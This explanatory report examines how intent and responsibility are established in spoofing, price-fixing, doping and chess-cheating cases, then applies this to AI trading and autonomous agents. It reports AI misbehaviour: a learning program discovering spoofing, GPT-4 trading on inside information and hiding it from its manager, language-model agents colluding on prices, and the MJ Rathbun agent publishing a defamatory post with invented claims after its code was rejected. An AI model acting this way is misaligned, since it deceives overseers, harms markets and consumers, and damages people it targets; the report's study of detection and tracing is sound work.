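Market regulators rarely miss activity the way an arms control inspector may miss a hidden site, because every order on an exchange comes through an account and the exchange records it. Regulators more often struggle to prove why a trader placed an order, and the rule against spoofing depends on that intent.

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge how many people want to buy or sell. The US Congress banned it in futures markets in 2010.

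### How a spoof works

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices at which people are willing to buy and sell. In an invented market for corn futures (contracts to deliver 5,000 bushels of corn at a later date), buyers are bidding $3.04 a bushel and sellers are asking $3.06. To get five contracts cheaply, a trader places an order to buy them at $3.03 and another order to sell 300 contracts at $3.05.

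| Moment | Highest bid | Lowest asking price | Contracts wanted | Contracts for sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trader acts | $3.04 | $3.06 | 40 | 40 |
| After he places both orders | $3.04 | $3.05 | 45 | 340 |
| After the other buyers withdraw | $3.03 | $3.05 | 5 | 340 |

The other buyers see far more corn for sale than anyone seems to want, so they expect the price to fall and withdraw their bids. A worried seller accepts the best remaining bid, which is the trader's. He then cancels his large order. When the market recovers, he does the same thing in reverse and sells his five contracts at $3.07. He makes 4 cents a bushel on 25,000 bushels, or $1,000. Until he cancels the large order, he risks having to sell 1.5 million bushels if someone accepts it.

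Spoofing is the offence of placing an order while planning to cancel it. Cancelling is not suspicious in itself, because honest traders also cancel when something changes, such as the price of a related contract.

### The trial of Michael Coscia

In 2015 a federal jury in Chicago convicted Michael Coscia, who had traded copper, oil and other futures by computer. He was the first trader convicted under the ban on spoofing, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First-Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017).

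*USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the ruling that upheld Coscia's conviction, describes one of his copper trades. Coscia pushed the price up with large buy orders and sold five contracts. He then placed orders to sell 184 contracts, which pushed the price down, and bought five contracts back slightly cheaper. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

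Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have accepted them while they were open. The prosecution therefore had to prove what he intended when he placed them.

The most direct evidence came from Jeremiah Park, who wrote Coscia's trading programs and testified that Coscia wanted large orders that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), as soon as someone accepted part of one, or once the small order had gone through. The small orders had no such cancellation rules. When regulators asked Coscia why, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

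The trading records fitted Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders accepted 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Of his large orders, 0.57 per cent stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of those from other high-frequency traders. Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that the evidence taken together easily could. The trial judge had sentenced Coscia to three years in prison.

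Coscia also argued that the ban was too vague, because high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders and nothing tangible separated his orders from theirs. The court answered that the ban's intent requirement separates them, and that prosecutors can charge only people they think had that intent.

### When the program works it out for itself

Park could explain the programs because he had written their rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and repeats those that earn rewards, so no one writes such rules. David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) tested this method in a simulated stock market. Byrd first trained a detector on a program he had designed to spoof. He then replaced that program with one that learned only to maximise profit, and it discovered spoofing by itself. When Byrd used the detector to penalise spoofing, the program stopped spoofing and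 still made money, though less than before.

If a firm ran a program like Byrd's in a real market, its trading records might look much like Coscia's, but nobody could testify to having asked for a decoy. A prosecutor would have a better case against a trader who noticed the pattern and left the program running, because the trader would know what its next large orders were for. The trader would be much like a commander who keeps using a weapon after learning that it hits schools.

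Agents built on language models work from written instructions, which can be evidence of intent, as the hackers' messages to Claude were in the 2025 espionage campaign. But an agent may also break market rules when its instructions are innocent. In 2023 researchers at Apollo Research gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a simulated job as a trader and a tip based on inside information. Nobody told it to use the tip, but it usually did, and then hid the reason from its manager.

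### Identity and intent

Market rules rely on identity and intent, and AI affects them very differently.

Identity is easier to establish than intent. Brokers must check who their customers are, and firms that handle other people's trades must register. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail records orders, cancellations and trades in shares and options. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange requires each order to carry a code for the person or team responsible for it, even if a program sent it. European firms must report which algorithm made an investment decision. Most of these rules still work when an AI agent trades through a customer's account, because the account still has an owner. Criminals can use stolen or borrowed accounts, but they could do that before AI.

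Intent matters most in the rules on fraud, manipulation and spoofing. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, point out that one of the main rules against manipulating commodity markets requires intent or recklessness, and they think such rules presuppose a person capable of either. Joe Hall, a partner at Davis Polk, argues in the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law* that manipulation law has always assumed someone who means to mislead the market. American hacking law also relies on intent, which is a weakness when an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter.

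### Charging the firm instead

Regulators can often avoid the question of intent by charging a firm with poor supervision. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, requires registered firms to supervise their staff diligently. A firm breaks this rule if its supervisory system is inadequate or it does not apply the system properly. The CFTC does not have to prove that anyone broke another rule.

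The CFTC used this rule against the bank Citigroup in January 2017. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Citigroup Global Markets Inc*, five of the bank's traders placed more than 2,500 spoofing orders in US Treasury futures between July 2011 and December 2012. Most of them had received no guidance on spoofing except one compliance alert. The bank had no adequate system for detecting spoofing and found out only when the exchange asked about suspicious orders.

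The firm had missed an obvious warning in January 2012, when a junior trader in Tokyo offered 4,000 contracts that he meant to cancel. He had watched colleagues spoof during his training in New York. Other traders accepted most of the offer before he could cancel it, and he lost money. He phoned several colleagues and the head of the desk to explain. His supervisor told him it was "not a smart thing to do", but nobody reported it to the compliance department.

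Citigroup paid $25 million without admitting or denying the findings. The CFTC held it responsible for its traders' spoofing, because they were acting as its employees, and for failing to supervise them. Two of the traders later paid $350,000 and $200,000 and accepted six-month trading bans, according to the CFTC (2017). The traders knew what they were doing, so intent was present, but the CFTC could have brought the supervision charge without it.

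A case from 2012 is closer to what an AI agent might do. Faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Although nobody had intended the orders, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

This approach works well for banks and trading firms that run their own AI systems. It resembles negligence more than strict liability, so a bank that tested its agent carefully and watched it closely might pay nothing for spoofing it failed to catch. It also requires a registered firm to charge, but an agent's operator may be an ordinary customer.

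### Agents for ordinary investors

Brokers began offering AI trading agents to the public in 2026. By June at least ten trading platforms had launched one, according to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*. Some let an agent only look at an account, some let it propose trades for the customer to approve, and some let it trade alone in a separate account. Interactive Brokers started in June by sending every agent order to the customer for review. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* now advertises trading without confirmation of each order, limited to money the customer sets aside.

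Robinhood, a broker popular with small investors, announced its version on 27 May (Robinhood, 2026). Customers connect an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT to a dedicated account. By Robinhood's second-quarter results, nearly 100,000 customers had such accounts, which held just over $100 million in total. In September it reported about 200,000 customers and $1.6 billion of trades, according to Finder, a comparison site.

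The average account therefore held about $1,000 in the summer, too little to spoof a heavily traded share. Agents could do more damage in a thinly traded share, or if thousands of them reacted to the same news in the same way.

The brokers' terms make the customer responsible. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* says "all investment decisions are yours", and its *Put institutional power to work* says the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* also disclaims responsibility for decisions based on information from a connected AI service.

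Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing an agent before its release, covers spoofing directly. Testers accept full responsibility for manipulative trading by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". The public terms do not go into this detail, but they put all the risk of the agent's orders on the customer.

The Husch Blackwell lawyers read the public terms as suggesting that customers are responsible even for crimes committed by the AI. A contract can determine whether the broker or the customer bears a loss, but it cannot make the customer criminally responsible for what the AI does, because it does not bind regulators or prosecutors and cannot give him an intention he did not have.

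Asking customers to approve each trade does not fully solve the problem either, because a customer who sees an order to sell 300 contracts at $3.05 cannot tell that the agent plans to cancel it. Logs are more useful. Finder reports that Robinhood's staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what it did. If the two match, the customer probably intended the trade; otherwise, the records would help clear him.

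### Questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of the House, and five colleagues sent the SEC 13 questions about these products. They asked what liability AI developers bear, when a developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses someone else's agent. They also asked whether the SEC had studied the risk that agents trained on similar data would all trade in the same direction.

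They wanted answers by 31 July, but no public reply has appeared. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found none by mid-August and noted that agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or not at all.

In a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already said in general terms that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". That covers a bank that runs its own agent. It is less helpful when one company builds the model, a broker provides the account and a customer connects them, because each can argue that another deployed the tool.

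### Proposals to change the intent rule

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell think Congress could settle who is accountable. If it does not, they expect years of litigation, as happened with cryptocurrency. In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), the legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher argued that the intent test itself weakens deterrence, because an algorithm cannot legally form an intent and its user's intentions are often impossible to establish.

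Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, regulators can already fine a trader whose orders give misleading signals about supply or demand, whether or not the trader meant to mislead. Criminal charges generally still require intent. This division seems sensible for AI agents, since nobody would go to prison for a manipulative strategy that a program found on its own, but the risk of a fine would give its operator a reason to look for such strategies.

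The objection to a rule based on effects is that intent currently protects honest traders who cancel most of their orders. Such a rule would need another way to tell them apart from spoofers. Coscia's records suggest comparing a trader's small and large orders. Other traders accepted his small orders about 445 times as often as his large ones, and a compliance director at another exchange testified that traders normally have a single cancellation rate. But a learning program might settle just below any fixed threshold, so regulators would probably need to treat such figures as grounds for an inquiry, not as proof.

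### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Programs can also learn to cooperate against their customers. The best-known early experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues, who simulated a market with two sellers, each using a simple learning program to set its prices. In every round, each program chose one of 15 prices after seeing the previous round's prices. It kept a running estimate of each choice's long-run profit and experimented less over time. The programs could not communicate and were instructed only to make a profit.

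The researchers measured the result with an index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a single monopolist would. If competition would yield a profit of 100 and monopoly 150, an index of 0.8 means a profit of 140. The programs mostly scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Under the original settings, the index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

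High prices alone might have meant that the programs were bad at competing, so the researchers forced one program to undercut the other. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and over several rounds both returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels keep prices high.

Sceptics pointed out that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds would take almost a year. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also argued that high prices in such simulations can arise because the programs stop experimenting too early.

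Language models removed much of the delay. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first released in 2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. The models reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although their instructions didn't mention collusion. A small change in wording affected the result, with higher prices when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

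*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, studied collusion in simulated financial markets. The traders were learning programs with some information about an asset's value. A trader who buys aggressively on such information raises the price and uses up the profit, so the traders earn more as a group if each trades timidly. The programs came to do this in two ways. In calm markets, they traded timidly until a price movement suggested that one of them had traded aggressively, then traded aggressively as punishment. In noisy markets, a program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck permanently stopped making such trades. When all the programs made this mistake, they all earned more.

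In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported a more blatant case. It had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balances. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, wrote to its three competitors proposing common prices, and they agreed. Because this was a simulation with an unusually forceful instruction, it shows that a capable model can fix prices but not how often a company's pricing agent would.

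There is less evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used it, and they could not see how it worked.

### Why antitrust law looks for an agreement

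The main American law against price-fixing, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Two petrol stations break the law if they agree on a price, but not if they both keep prices high by watching each other's signs. The usual justification is that a judge could not sensibly order a business to ignore its competitors' prices.

Competitors who agree to fix prices break the law even if they use software to do it. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors by using pricing algorithms. Cases in which several competitors share the same software are harder. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and in November 2025 proposed a settlement restricting the company's use of competitors' private data. A California law in force since January 2026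 covers pricing algorithms that competitors share and makes lawsuits over them easier to bring.

Calvano's programs shared neither data nor software, and their owners agreed on nothing, so the Sherman Act probably does not apply to them. In the vending machine case, however, the agents exchanged messages that amounted to a deal. A court could reasonably hold that the companies made that deal through their agents, since each company chose to let its agent write to competitors.

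The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair competition without proving an agreement, but intent can still matter. In 1984 an appeals court stopped the Commission from using that power against petrol additive makers that had adopted similar practices independently. The judges wanted evidence of bad intent or of the absence of a legitimate business reason.

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law examine a program's strategy directly. Nobody can inspect a manager's plan to punish a rival's price cut, so courts look for the conversations that led to it. With a program, investigators could simulate a rival's price cut, as Calvano and his colleagues did, and ban programs that respond with punishment.

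This would miss the timid traders in noisy markets, because they punish nobody. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang suggest an audit that might catch them. The auditor uses a seller's records to estimate how much more it could have earned by consistently choosing different prices, given what its rivals charged. A seller that keeps passing up profitable price cuts fails. The auditor doesn't have to show an agreement or intent, so sellers who are bad at setting prices would fail too.

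Companies could also try to prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested this with language models that chose how much to produce in a simulated market. Without controls, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a ban on collusion to the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it. A monitoring system that logged signs of coordination and imposed penalties reduced severe collusion to about 6 per cent of runs.

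## Doping and computer cheating in chess: sport's rules on fault and proof

Regulators who suspect a trader of spoofing have to work out what he intended, but an athlete with a steroid in her urine has broken anti-doping rules whether or not she meant to take it. Chess has no equivalent of a urine test for computer help, so its officials have to infer cheating from a player's moves or catch him with a device.

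### The anti-doping rule

Most sports follow the World Anti-Doping Agency's (WADA's) code. The *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the central rule of earlier versions. Article 2.1 makes it an athlete's "personal duty to ensure that no Prohibited Substance enters their bodies". If a laboratory finds a banned substance in her sample, she has committed a violation, and nobody has to prove that she was careless or knew about it. She also loses her result in the competition where she gave the sample.

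Attribution is easy in doping cases because the sample came from the athlete's body and the rule holds her responsible for what it contains, so officials can establish a violation without considering culpability. The main weakness is that the sample may be unreliable. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials swapped athletes' tainted urine for clean urine stored earlier. Laboratories also make mistakes. If the athlete shows that a breach of laboratory procedure could reasonably have caused the result, the anti-doping body has to prove that it did not.

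Fault still affects the penalty. The table lists the bans for a first offence involving drugs such as steroids, which people rarely take by accident.

| What the athlete can show | Ban |
|---|---|
| Nothing that helps her | 4 years |
| How the drug got into her body, and that taking it had nothing to do with sport | 3 years |
| How it got there, and that the violation was not intentional | 2 years, or less if she was not much at fault |
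| Not how it got there, but strong scientific evidence against intentional use | 2 years, in exceptional cases |
| A contaminated source, and no significant fault | From a reprimand to 2 years |
| No fault at all | None |

For drugs that people more often take innocently, the ban starts at two years and rises to four only if the anti-doping body proves intent. Someone who takes cocaine outside competition, for reasons unrelated to sport, gets a two-month ban. Intent includes knowingly disregarding a significant risk, so a reckless athlete can get the same ban as a deliberate cheat.

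The three-year tier is new, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. So is the broad category of contaminated sources, which covers food, drink and skin contact. The previous Code allowed more flexible treatment only for contaminated products such as supplements.

### Jannik Sinner's positive tests

On 10 March 2024, during a tournament at Indian Wells in California, the Italian tennis player Jannik Sinner gave a urine sample that contained traces of clostebol, a steroid, at 121 picograms (trillionths of a gram) per millilitre. A second sample eight days later contained 122.

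The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) charged Sinner. ITIA's *Decision of the Independent Tribunal* (2024) gives the explanation that both sides accepted. Sinner's fitness coach had bought a healing spray containing clostebol over the counter in Italy. On 3 March Sinner's physiotherapist, Giacomo Naldi, cut a finger on a scalpel. Sinner noticed the bandage and asked whether Naldi was using anything on the cut, and Naldi truthfully said no. Two days later the fitness coach recommended the spray. Naldi used it every morning until 13 March, while giving Sinner daily massages without gloves. Sinner had a skin condition that left small cuts on his back and feet.

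Three scientists found this plausible, and two of them did not know whose samples they were assessing. One added that such tiny amounts would not have improved Sinner's performance even if he had taken the drug on purpose. In August 2024 the tribunal found two violations but no fault. Sinner lost his prize money and ranking points from Indian Wells but received no ban.

WADA appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, seeking to ban Jannik Sinner for up to two years (ANSA, *Sinner accepts 3-mt ban in WADA deal over clostebol*, 2025). In February 2025 the two sides settled on a three-month ban. WADA accepted that Sinner had not intended to cheat and had gained nothing, but insisted that "an athlete bears responsibility for the entourage's negligence", according to CBS News. The ban ended on 4 May, three weeks before the French Open, so he missed no Grand Slam tournament. Novak Djokovic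 spoke of favouritism (DW, *Tennis world in uproar after Jannik Sinner's mild doping ban*, 2025).

A tribunal could not have imposed a three-month ban under the rules at the time. According to Bird & Bird, an athlete even slightly at fault for contamination through skin contact faced a ban of at least a year, while one with no fault faced no ban. The ITIA said a three-month ban was possible only by agreement. From January, a panel that finds an athlete slightly at fault can impose one itself.

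### What the rule costs innocent athletes

Other athletes with similar explanations were punished more harshly. The Norwegian skier Therese Johaug used a cream containing clostebol on sunburn after an experienced team doctor assured her that it was allowed. The court held that she should have checked for herself, since the packaging carried a doping warning, and banned her for 18 months. The Italian tennis player Sara Errani was banned for ten months after her mother's medication got into a family meal. But the French player Richard Gasquet avoided a ban after testing positive for cocaine, which he had picked up by kissing a woman he met in a restaurant. The court decided that he could not have known of the risk.

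Under strict liability, someone still has to find out what happened, and that job falls to the athlete, who has to identify the spray, pill or person responsible. Sinner could afford good lawyers and had witnesses who admitted their mistakes. An equally innocent athlete who cannot find the source will usually get a four-year ban.

Sabotage in sport is similar to a false flag attack. An athlete avoids a ban if she proves that a rival spiked her drink despite all her care. If her coach or husband spiked it, she may get a shorter ban but cannot claim she was without fault, because under the Code she is responsible for the people she trusts with her food and drink.

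The rule is harsh, but a softer one would be easy to exploit. If officials had to prove intent, any doper could blame a masseur, and investigators could seldom show what had happened in a private house. The rule also makes athletes careful. Sinner had hired a fitness coach with a degree in pharmaceutical technology partly to avoid this sort of accident, and he once reprimanded Naldi for not watching his water bottles properly. The rule is less useful against the people who supply the drugs. Anyone who gives a banned drug to an athlete faces a ban of between four years and life, but officials have to prove who did it.

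### Carlsen and Niemann

A free chess engine (a program that plays chess) such as Stockfish can beat any human, and consulting one leaves no trace in a player's blood. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan writes in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained* (2025) that a chess game contains nothing like the "chemical antibodies" of a medical test. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, has approved his method for detecting cheating.

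In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at a tournament in St Louis and withdrew the next day. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. Carlsen replied that Niemann had "cheated more – and more recently – than he has publicly admitted", according to the consultancy Oxera's *Computer move?*. Chess.com, the largest chess site, then published its conclusion that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, though it had found no direct proof that he had cheated in person.

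Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A judge dismissed the case in June 2023, the parties settled that August, and Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again. In December FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. Nobody produced evidence that Niemann had help in St Louis, but he had no way to prove he played unaided.

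### Judging a player by the moves

Regan's method compares a player's moves with the ones an engine considers best. Stronger players match the engine more often. On average a player rated 1400 matches it on 39 per cent of moves, one rated 2100 on about 50 per cent, and one rated 2800, near the top of the game, on 61 per cent. The method then measures how surprising a player's result is:

z = (matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

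Over 100 moves, a player rated 2100 should match the engine about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5, the same as for the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. If she matches it 65 times, her z-score is 15 / 5 = 3. An honest player would do that well about once in 750 attempts.

Regan uses a quick version of this test to screen whole tournaments and a slower one for anyone who looks suspicious. The slower test accounts for the positions a player faced, and it often clears her because many of them had an obvious best move.

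A rare result is not the same as probable guilt. Suppose a test catches every cheat and wrongly flags only one honest player in 1,000. Regan puts the rate of cheating at about 1 in 10,000 for games in person and about 1 in 50 online. Among 100,000 players, the test would give these results:

| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats, all flagged | 10 | 2,000 |
| Honest players flagged | 100 | 98 |
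| Chance that a flagged player cheated | 9% | 95% |

The test is the same in both columns and wrongly flags almost the same number of people. But when games are played in person, a flagged player is probably innocent, because so few players cheat.

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) therefore set a very high threshold for presuming cheating, a z above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online. A player who exceeds it has to prove her innocence. A z of 2.50 or more counts only in support of other evidence. Regan estimates that FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year. If everyone were honest, about 600 would exceed 2.50 by chance, but a result above 5.00 would occur only about once in 35 years.

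Like the anti-doping rule, the presumption shifts the burden to the competitor, and FIDE does not have to show how the help reached her. But it is harder to rebut, because an honest player accused of cheating has only her word that she thought of the moves herself, whereas Sinner could point to a spray.

So many people play chess online that even a very accurate test wrongly flags many of them. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com has about 200 million members and closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules. The company does not publish the details of its methods. If it tested every member once at FIDE's online threshold, it would flag more than 2,000 honest people, although nearly all the flags would be correct.

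Accusers can also create false positives by searching a player's games for an odd result. In 2023 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly questioned a run in which Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, had scored 45.5 points from 46 online games. Chess.com replied that such runs should be expected from someone who had played thousands of games, often against much weaker opponents, as Nakamura had.

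FIDE treats reckless accusations as an offence, but players can report a suspicion privately to an official during a tournament. FIDE's management board and its Fair Play Commission have both brought complaints against Kramnik over his public claims about other players (FIDE, 2026). Few other institutions that rely on attribution punish a false accusation in itself. A false accusation by one state against another, for example, may be lawful.

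### Engines that play like people

Comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's helps detect cheating partly because Stockfish does not play like a person, but researchers now build engines that do. Maia-3, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), predicted the move a human played 57.1 per cent of the time, and a user can set it to any rating. Its predecessor, Maia-2, reproduces typical human mistakes as well as good moves, as *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains.

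These models used to be less accurate for the best players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) improved on this by having a human-like model suggest moves and a conventional engine check them. The combination predicted 66.1 per cent of moves by players rated above 3000 in fast games on the site Lichess, compared with 60.1 per cent for Maia-3. The combination can also learn an individual's style. Carlson had to clean the data first, because at that level between 76 and 98 per cent of it came from openly labelled bots or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules.

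An engine that plays like a human makes cheating harder to detect, but mainly when the cheat settles for a modest gain. Suppose a player rated 2100 uses an engine that plays like a person rated 2400. On Regan's figures, she would match Stockfish on about 55 per cent of moves instead of 50. Over 300 moves, roughly one tournament, that is 165 matches instead of 150, with a standard deviation of about 8.7, so z is only 1.7. Evidence would build up over further tournaments, but a talented teenager improving quickly would produce the same evidence. FIDE dismisses any complaint based only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for her rating, which protects the teenager but also some cheats.

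Cheats may need little help. Keren found that in games between engines, even one or two well-chosen moves from a stronger engine made a large difference. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, argue that a single overall score can miss such help because it ignores the order of a player's moves, and they propose a test that takes the order into account. Human-like models could also help investigators by showing how a particular player normally plays.

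### Where the anti-doping rule would work

Anti-doping officials know who the athletes are and can find them. Leading athletes have to tell officials where they will be, and three missed tests or filing failures in 12 months count as a violation. Officials also control sample collection, and they can take away an athlete's result and ban her.

In-person chess tournaments have most of these advantages and a similar rule for devices. A player who brings a phone into the playing hall breaks the rules even if she never uses it. Officials at the 2025 World Cup in Goa scanned players, including the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju (Nair (2025), in *FIDE World Cup 2025*).

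When officials find a phone that isn't on a player, they have to work out who left it there. In October 2024 officials at the Spanish team championship found one in a toilet, where anyone might have left it. They suspected the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko, partly because the handwriting on a note with the phone seemed to match his. FIDE eventually banned him for three years, with one year suspended, and revoked his title, according to ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case*.

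In online chess, the organiser does not control the room each player sits in. At official online events, FIDE tries to recreate the conditions of a venue by requiring cameras, microphones and shared screens. An ordinary chess site can disqualify only an account. It can do this without knowing who owns the account, but an anonymous player can then open another.

Cyberattacks and unmarked drones meet almost none of these conditions. An attacker does not register in advance or submit to tests, and no organiser can cancel the result of an attack. The beneficiary is also harder to identify. When an athlete has steroids in her blood, she is the one who would have kept the medal, but several governments might gain from the same attack, so punishing the apparent beneficiary would reward false-flag attacks. Strict liability for AI developers would not depend on who benefits, but a victim would still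 have to trace the AI agent to its developer.

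## Tracing an AI agent to its owner: identifiers, logs and planted markers

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh describes the incident on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

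Nobody knew whose agent it was. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers, so no single company could switch it off. Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone claiming to be the owner to send him a code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of one of Shambaugh's later posts, quotes the operator's explanation. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and then mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator replied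 "you should act more professional" and left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

It was clear from the start that the post came from the agent, because the agent published it through its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The party responsible for the agent has apologised but has not been publicly identified, and the AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown.

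Responsibility for the attack is uncertain too. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it and pretended to be an AI. The agent's public activity supports the first explanation. It worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in, according to another post that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Its personality file included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that line first appeared.

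The same week, the news site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted it and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thought this showed the ordinary system working, since readers knew whom to blame, as they did not with the agent. Shambaugh argues in the second part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that hiring, journalism and law all assume "that every action can be traced to an individual".

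### How many agents does one person run?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million of them. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled these accounts, an average of 88 each, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*. That average is inflated because a Wiz researcher had registered about 500,000 of the accounts himself, according to The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All*. Without his accounts, it would be about 59.

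Moltbook also had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI or to a person running a script. An investigator starting from a post could not have assumed that an agent wrote it, or that two agents had different owners.

### The victim and the vendor each hold half the evidence

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem and tests a way to solve it. A person whom an agent harasses can see its messages but not the account behind them. If the agent uses a hosted model, the vendor can see the account and every request, but not what the agent does in the outside world. The vendor's logs may therefore identify the account responsible, but the vendor doesn't know which customer to look at. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in this position until their separate investigations connected.

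Chocron and colleagues do not think agents are inherently more anonymous than people. An agent uses the same accounts, networks and payment systems and leaves the same kinds of record. For example, an investigator could probably have identified MJ Rathbun's operator, because GitHub hosted the agent's account and blog, and someone had opened accounts with the model vendors. Police or a court could have asked each company in turn for its records.

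But that takes months of skilled work per case, and agents can produce cases much faster than investigators can close them. Chocron and colleagues therefore call the problem one of "throughput, not feasibility". They compare it with the public catalogue of software flaws, where submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The American standards agency NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew.

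### Planting a marker

Their method connects the two halves of the evidence by putting something recognisable into text that the agent is about to read. It has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a marker where the agent will read it.
2. It notes when the agent read the marker, and sends the marker and a narrow span of time to each participating vendor.
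3. Each vendor searches the sessions (separate runs of a model for a customer) that were active in that span.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that match. It can then warn, slow down or suspend the account, or give the authority what it needs for a legal request.

MJ Rathbun would have been easy to trace with a planted marker, because it checked GitHub for mentions of itself and answered them. An authority could have put the marker in a comment on the agent's rejected code. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. But the authority would have asked all of them to search their logs, and it needed a match only from the company whose model had read the comment.

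The method is harder to use on an agent that nobody can contact, because the authority has to guess where the agent will go next. Guessing is realistic if the agent keeps harassing the same person or works through a company's staff in order. If the guess is wrong, usually no agent reads the marker and the search finds nothing.

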